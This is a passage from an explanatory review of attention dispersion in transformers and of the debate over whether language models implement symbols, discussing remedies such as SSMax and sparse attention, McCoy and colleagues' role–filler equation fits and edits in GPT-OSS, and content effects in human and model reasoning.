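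As for the third premise, a system that inherits a component's limits doesn't always inherit its errors, because a later step can remove them. For example, choosing the highest score discards any error too small to change which score is highest.

The conclusion is therefore too broad, and Rocha and colleagues do not defend it in that form. They restrict their analysis of curves to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and their analysis of relations to networks that fit a separate vector to each entity. Transformers, however, normalise their states, and language models build most new names from familiar tokens. The argument still gives reason for concern about long inputs and long chains, where a network may have to make finer distinctions than its training required.

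### What can be done about it

A head can delay dispersion by learning larger gaps between scores. An item whose score leads all the others by 20 keeps half the attention even among 485 million items. But Veličković and colleagues prove that a wide spread of scores requires large query and key weights or large states, and they argue that forcing those weights up encourages overfitting and makes the head more likely to rank a wrong item first. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so it can't correct a head that ranks close items wrongly.

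Another remedy, SSMax, makes the temperature depend on length by multiplying the scores by s · ln n, where s is a learned number. If the right item's original lead is g, it gets n^(sg) times the weight of each wrong item, which outgrows the number of wrong items whenever sg is greater than 1. With sg = 1.5, the right item holds 97% of the weight among 1,000 items and 99% among 10,000, but with sg = 0.5 its share still shrinks towards zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which attributes retrieval failures in texts of around a million tokens to dispersion, tests SSMax with a starting value of 0.43 for s. At that value, sg is greater than 1 only if the original lead exceeds about 2.3.

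Researchers disagree about how fast the multiplier should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives ln n from a model in which the gaps between the highest scores stay about the same size as the text grows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) reviews analyses that give the square root of ln n when scores follow a bell curve. It also finds that learned multipliers grow more slowly than ln n on both of its datasets.

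Lowering the temperature addresses only dispersion, no matter how fast it is lowered. It cannot help when a wrong item has the highest score, and *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) proves that when wrong items are correlated, there are conditions under which no temperature works, even one that depends on the data. When Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature of their trained network for each input, accuracy at 4,096 items rose only from 22.6% to 24.9%.

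Hard selection removes low-scoring items instead of outweighing them. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over only the k highest scores does not disperse. If k is 16, a correct item that scores 5 higher than the others keeps 91% of the weight in a text of any length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a function that can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero and adapts its sharpness to the length of the text. The resulting model recalled paired items with 95.3% accuracy in inputs 1,000 times longer than those in training. However, Mohsenvand reports that the same method reached only 62.7% on the priority task at 4,096 items. The method still has to rank the items correctly before it can discard the rest.

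Selecting a single item at each step also limits how much error carries over, because the next step starts from a clean value. Language models do something similar when they write out intermediate results. Choosing a token discards small errors in the scores, unless those errors have already changed which token is chosen. Such hard choices make training difficult, as in Brösamle's exact-match models, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about how to adjust them. Mohsenvand's networks make hard choices when they compute an answer but use the slope of a smooth function to adjust their weights.

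Finally, real contexts are bounded, while the dispersion lemma describes what happens as n goes to infinity. A model limited to a million tokens needs a lead of only 18.4 to put 99% of the weight on one of them. Restricting a head to a window of nearby tokens lowers the requirement further. Veličković and colleagues add that the relevant limit is the largest number of items the head was trained on, so a head can fail well within the context length a developer advertises. Limiting length also doesn't make similar items easier to tell apart. Language models already confuse neighbouring entries in lists of 20 groups, far too few for dispersion alone to overwhelm a lead of 5.

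## Are these mechanisms symbols or approximations of symbols?

Since the 1980s, cognitive scientists have argued about whether a network that only approximates symbol lookup can contain symbols. They can now look inside language models for evidence.

### The positions

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system guarantees this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule. They argued that the neural networks of the time offered no such guarantee, and that a network could provide one only by implementing a symbol system. If they are right, the roles and fillers inside a language model are real symbols, which the network implements.

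McCoy and colleagues agree that networks contain symbols, but not that networks implement them exactly. They defend limitivism, which Smolensky, a member of the team, proposed in 1988. According to this view, networks get closer to symbol systems as some condition improves, such as the amount of training or the size of the network, but in practice never match them exactly. The team doesn't say which condition matters, so the view is hard to test directly.

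Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbols can describe the problem a mind solves without being part of how the mind solves it. They borrow this distinction from the vision researcher David Marr. One can explain a bird's flight through aerodynamics, which covers what wings have to achieve, or through the feathers and muscles that achieve it. Similarly, logic may specify which conclusions are correct, which Marr called the computational level, while a person or a network reaches them by some other process at the algorithmic level.

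They mainly argue that the traditional evidence for symbols in the mind no longer separates people from networks. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, understand sentences they have never heard and learn rules from a few examples, and networks now do all of this to some degree. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated in one study had a syntactic structure absent from its training data. Networks trained on thousands of small learning problems, a method called meta-learning, can pick up a new rule from a few examples. In some experiments, these networks reproduced people's mistakes more closely than purely symbolic models did.

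Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. If networks succeed because they implement symbols, their success is not evidence that minds work without symbols. Researchers have to trace the behaviour to its internal causes before they can use it as evidence for either side. McCoy is an author of both papers, and the later one reports evidence about these internal causes.

Marcus holds that reasoning requires operations over variables and that current language models lack them. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) includes such operations among three ideas from symbolic AI that he considers indispensable. He told Hoffmann in the interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He compares this to the difference between a list of all the even numbers and the meaning of "even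 number". In his view, networks work with the list, so they fail on inputs far from their training data.

If language models turned out to operate over variables, Marcus would be wrong about the models but could still be right about what reasoning requires.

Marcus also recommends combining networks with symbolic programs. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks adding a hand-built symbolic part is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American. This dispute is about engineering, since a network might learn symbols without help and still learn them faster with help, as the Emergent Symbol Binding Network did.

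The positions about networks predict different things:

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks implement symbols | Changing a role or filler inside the network always has the effect that the rule predicts | Errors that depend on which filler occupies the role |
| Networks approximate symbols | Most changes have the predicted effect, and the exceptions shrink as conditions improve | Exceptions that stay the same size |
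| Symbols describe only the problem | Networks succeed without internal roles and fillers | Changes to internal roles reliably alter the answer |
| Models lack operations over variables | Failure on values far from the training data | A learned rule that works for any value |

The table omits success on hard problems because such success is compatible with every position. For example, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as Marcus (2026) describes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. The proof is relevant to what such systems can do but does not settle how they do it. Marcus gives much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs.

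### Replacing a network's states with an equation

McCoy and colleagues look for symbols with a method called DISCOVER. It takes a tensor product representation and adjusts it to the network's own coordinates:

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for the i-th filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication that binds them, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The method has three steps:

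1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. A training procedure adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until E is as close as possible to the network's real state.
3. The researchers put E in place of the real state, let the rest of the network run and count how often the whole output is correct.

For example, let A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3, so that the pair CA is (3, 1). Suppose W turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), so that CA becomes (4, 2) and BA becomes (3, 1). The new numbers no longer show the letters directly, but replacing C with B in first place always subtracts (1, 1), whatever the second letter is. The equation fits a network only if its states follow this kind of regularity, and an ordinary network's states don't have to.

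The first tests used small networks (feedforward, recurrent and two kinds of transformer) that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each role was a position counted from both ends of the list, the networks gave almost the same answers with the equation in place of their own states. Average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations of network and task, and above 99% in the others.

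The fit depended on the choice of roles. Giving every letter the same role produced a poor fit, except when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours also worked less well than the successful scheme, even though it used 729 roles rather than 21. The successful scheme's fit therefore doesn't come simply from having many parameters.

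McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They examined the state at the full stop after a list or sentence, which could summarise everything before it. For each layer they studied, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from this state, then gave the decoder the equation's version of the state instead.

For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were right every time with both the real states and the equation. For lists of three to five nouns, they typically scored above 85% with the real states and did about equally well with the equation. Sentences with more varied syntax were harder, and the decoders often did much better on them with the equation. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 71% with the real states and 96% with the equation.

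These results show that the information is present in a regular form. They don't show that the language models use it, because the decoders were new networks that the researchers trained to extract it.

### Four domains in one model

A second set of experiments used the answers of GPT-OSS itself. The model performed six tasks in four domains:

| Domain | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 |
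| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. So no gamblers are polite agents. |
| Computer code | Apply a function to a list | If *change* puts Q at the front and y is S, M, V, then change(y) gives Q, S, M, V |
| Language | Make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" |

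The code task requires variable binding. Each program defines two functions and two lists in varying order, so the model has to connect each name with its definition or value.

McCoy and colleagues replaced the states of the input tokens in every layer, except those for text that was the same in every prompt, such as the instructions. Without this replacement, GPT-OSS's accuracy was 76% on the logic problems, 94% on the passive sentences and over 96% on each of the other tasks. With the best set of roles, the replacement lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

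In that set, each token's state contains that token and all earlier ones. An item's role combines its place with the place of the token whose state contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at *poet* includes *spy* with a role that means roughly "subject noun, seen from the object noun". A set of roles in which each state held only its own token did worse, so the states combine information about several items.

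### Moving a word to another role

Because the equation is a sum, the researchers could subtract the term for one role–filler pair and add the term for another. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for *polite* as an adjective of the object and added the term for *polite* as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

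Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which variable a function receives | 96% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the runner" | 89.2% |
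| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Moving a relative clause can also require the model to change a verb from singular to plural, so the edit affects more than word order. In another test, edits usually worked when they followed sentence structure but usually failed when they followed only word order. GPT-OSS adds position only when it compares queries with keys, so its residual stream has no position vectors that the edits could have altered, and the role codes must have developed in training.

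The edits also suggest that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own token and structure across many tokens. Editing the state at a word was almost enough to replace it, but moving a word to a different role also required editing the states of other tokens.

This is much stronger evidence of roles than a probe alone could provide. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that symbols describe only the problem, because we couldn't predict from a description of the problem what happens when someone subtracts a particular vector from a network's states.

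### Does a good fit show that the model uses this structure?

A close fit could still come from something simpler than binding. The model might have one vector for "*cats* as subject" and an unrelated vector for "*cats* as object", like the networks Marcus discusses that have one unit for each combination. The equation is flexible enough to imitate a set of separate vectors like this.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some role–filler pairs when they fitted the equation. For example, the letter C might never appear in third place. If the network has a general way of binding C to a place, the equation can predict the missing vector from C in other places and from other letters in third place. If the network uses a separate vector for every pair, the missing vector can't be predicted from the others.

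The researchers compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose three letters in a list occupy unfamiliar places. A model without systematic binding might still infer from the equation which three letters are left over and which three places are empty. It could then guess among the six ways to match them and be right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

The equation clearly beat this baseline for all seven language models and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, at least when several pairs were unfamiliar. The exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and, among the small networks, the standard transformer that interleaved letters. As a check, the researchers built networks with and without systematic binding, and the equation generalised to new pairs only for the networks with systematic binding.

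So most of these networks do combine roles and fillers systematically, but the researchers tested only how a network represents familiar combinations. Although they withheld the pairs from the equation, the network had already met those pairs or similar ones in training. The result therefore doesn't settle Marcus's question, which is how a network handles new combinations.

A network may develop a compositional code for its training data without being able to extend it to new cases. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. They explain how this could happen using word vectors, where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen*. If *queen* had never occurred in training, its vector would be arbitrary and the sum would fail, even if the vectors for the other words were well organised.

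The fit also leaves most of the reasoning unexplained. McCoy and colleagues wrote the programs that assign roles, so those programs, not the equation, supply the information that *polite* modifies the object. Each term in the equation depends on only one filler, so no term represents the product of two numbers in a calculation. GPT-OSS has to combine the numbers in states that the researchers left alone, such as those that produce the answer. The method describes how the model stores the parts of a problem. The patching experiments on attention heads address more directly how the model identifies the roles of those parts and then applies a rule to them.

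The fit also doesn't prove that networks literally multiply vectors, because the major methods for coding structures as vectors, including those that Dhayalkar uses to interpret attention, are special cases of the same equation. McCoy and colleagues consider this acceptable because their claim is that networks bind roles to fillers and add up the results, which all of these methods do.

### Exact or approximate?

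McCoy and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking the symbols are only approximate. The first is that their edits worked only 90.3% of the time. But an edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the equation didn't fit perfectly, and GPT-OSS also makes mistakes without any edits. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how far the model itself departs from a symbol system.

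McCoy and colleagues' second reason is that the decoders for complex sentences did better with the equation's versions of the states than with real states, even though they had trained on real ones. They infer that the real states contain a noisy form of the symbolic structure, and that the equation restores its ideal form.

Another possible explanation is that the equation removes information the decoder doesn't need. A language model has to predict the next word, so its state at a full stop probably also contains information about topic, style and what might follow, most of which the equation leaves out. This could make the sentence easier to decode even if the original roles and fillers were exact. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether the part of the state that the equation leaves out helps the language model with anything else.

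Other experiments support approximation more directly. Yang and colleagues found that head outputs that mainly encode a variable also contain traces of the particular token, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models confuse neighbouring groups in long lists. Neither happens in a conventional program. But Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a physical computer also makes errors when its parts are unreliable. This reply is convincing if the errors look like random faults in a symbolic process, but less so if they depend on meaning or similarity.

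McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from exact symbols may even be useful, because they could let a network combine strict rules with knowledge of what is typical. Much of language seems to need both. If they are right, removing the departures would make a model more like a computer program but worse at handling language.

The edits count against a strong version of Marcus's claim that models lack operations over variables, because changing which variable a function receives alters the model's answer as the program requires. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which models have such operations but can't apply them to every value. Mohsenvand's small networks learned rules that work for inputs of any size, but no experiment has shown this for a large language model.

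### Learned or innate?

Fodor, Marcus and others have argued that people are born with some capacity for symbols. The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied started from random weights and had no component designed to hold roles, so symbolic structure can emerge from learning. This removes one argument for innateness, that learning could never produce symbols in a system without them.

Even if language models learn symbols from data, children may not learn them the same way. Language models train on trillions of words or pieces of words, while Griffiths and colleagues put a child's experience at roughly 10 million to 100 million words. Networks trained on as much language as a child receives, or on video from a child's point of view, don't yet show strong symbolic abilities. People might manage with less data because they have a built-in tendency towards symbols.

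The training data also contain a lot of structure that people created with symbols, such as code, mathematics and grammatical text. A network might develop roles and fillers only because its data came from systems that use them. Griffiths and colleagues consider this symbolic structure in the data essential to explaining why modern networks succeed. The point also applies to children, who grow up surrounded by language, although they learn to speak without reading code.

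Evidence from infants could help answer this question, but it has weakened. McCoy and colleagues cite the 1999 ABA/ABB experiment among the studies in which very young infants appear to process symbols, but two large replications have since failed to find the experiment's effect.

### When reasoning depends on subject matter

A rule over variables should work equally well whatever the variables stand for. Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject matter changes how well someone applies a rule. Griffiths and colleagues note that both people and language models judge the validity of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

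For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. This is one of them:

```
The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove.
The coffee gets ...   (warmer / colder)
```

In one problem, the coffee isn't on the stove, so it should get colder, and 79% of people said it would. When the researchers replaced *coffee* with *stew*, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. People were also more accurate about compass directions when a problem mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby painting.

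Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most resembled theirs. Its accuracy across types of problem correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. A second group of 70 participants tended to make the same mistakes when they saw a problem again, so people's errors weren't just lapses of attention.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation, such as *north* to *south*, and three that changed only the content, such as *painting* to *mountain*. They used activation patching to measure how each change affected the model's answer through each head. A head counted as abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation had the larger effect, and as content-sensitive if changing the content did.

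The content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than the abstraction-sensitive heads did, and they improved the prediction even when it already accounted for the model's own answers. Disabling them also made the model's answers less accurate and less like people's. Disabling the abstraction-sensitive heads changed how closely the answers resembled people's less than disabling random heads did. This pattern held on average across 15 models.

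One interpretation is that neither people nor models mainly use symbols in everyday reasoning. Both would respond to the whole situation, including details that are irrelevant to a rule. Studdiford and Lupyan prefer this view, although they don't deny that people and models can also represent abstract rules. Their view fits the argument by Griffiths and colleagues that networks may describe human thought more accurately than symbolic models do.

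It is also a problem for Marcus. If content effects prove that a language model has no operations over variables, they prove the same about people, whom he takes as the standard example of minds that have them. His own example of "even number" shows this. In an earlier study by Lupyan, people could state the rule for even numbers but sometimes took 798 for odd, and many of those who answered correctly still said it was "less even" than 400.

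A defender of symbols can answer that a person who knows a rule doesn't always apply it. Someone who gives the wrong answer about the stew can usually see the mistake once someone points it out. This is the distinction between competence, what a mind is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. It allows that people have symbols despite their errors, but the same defense must then apply to language models. Their errors would no longer show that they lack variables, and critics would have to look for evidence inside the models.

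Content could also affect reasoning before any rule applies. People heat stew on a stove, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to cook it. The painting may suggest a room, where people think of left and right rather than north and south. In both cases, the reader might interpret the situation differently and then apply a fully abstract rule to that interpretation. The problems can't distinguish this from pattern matching because they measure only the final answer.

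The comparison of heads is similarly limited because it tests one head at a time. It can miss abstract information that many heads share, and the edits to GPT-OSS suggest that structure is spread across the model. The best-performing models in the study also made far fewer of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and their answers resembled people's less. Strong content effects are therefore avoidable in neural networks.

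McCoy and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to detect content effects. Their sentences used occupations that made equally good subjects and objects, and their logic problems concerned gamblers, painters and polite agents, about whom readers have few relevant beliefs. A direct test would fit the same equation to valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, or invalid arguments with believable ones. If the roles stayed intact while the model gave the wrong answer, content would be interfering with how the model uses its symbols. If the roles changed with the content, the model's symbols would be less abstract than the neutral examples suggest.
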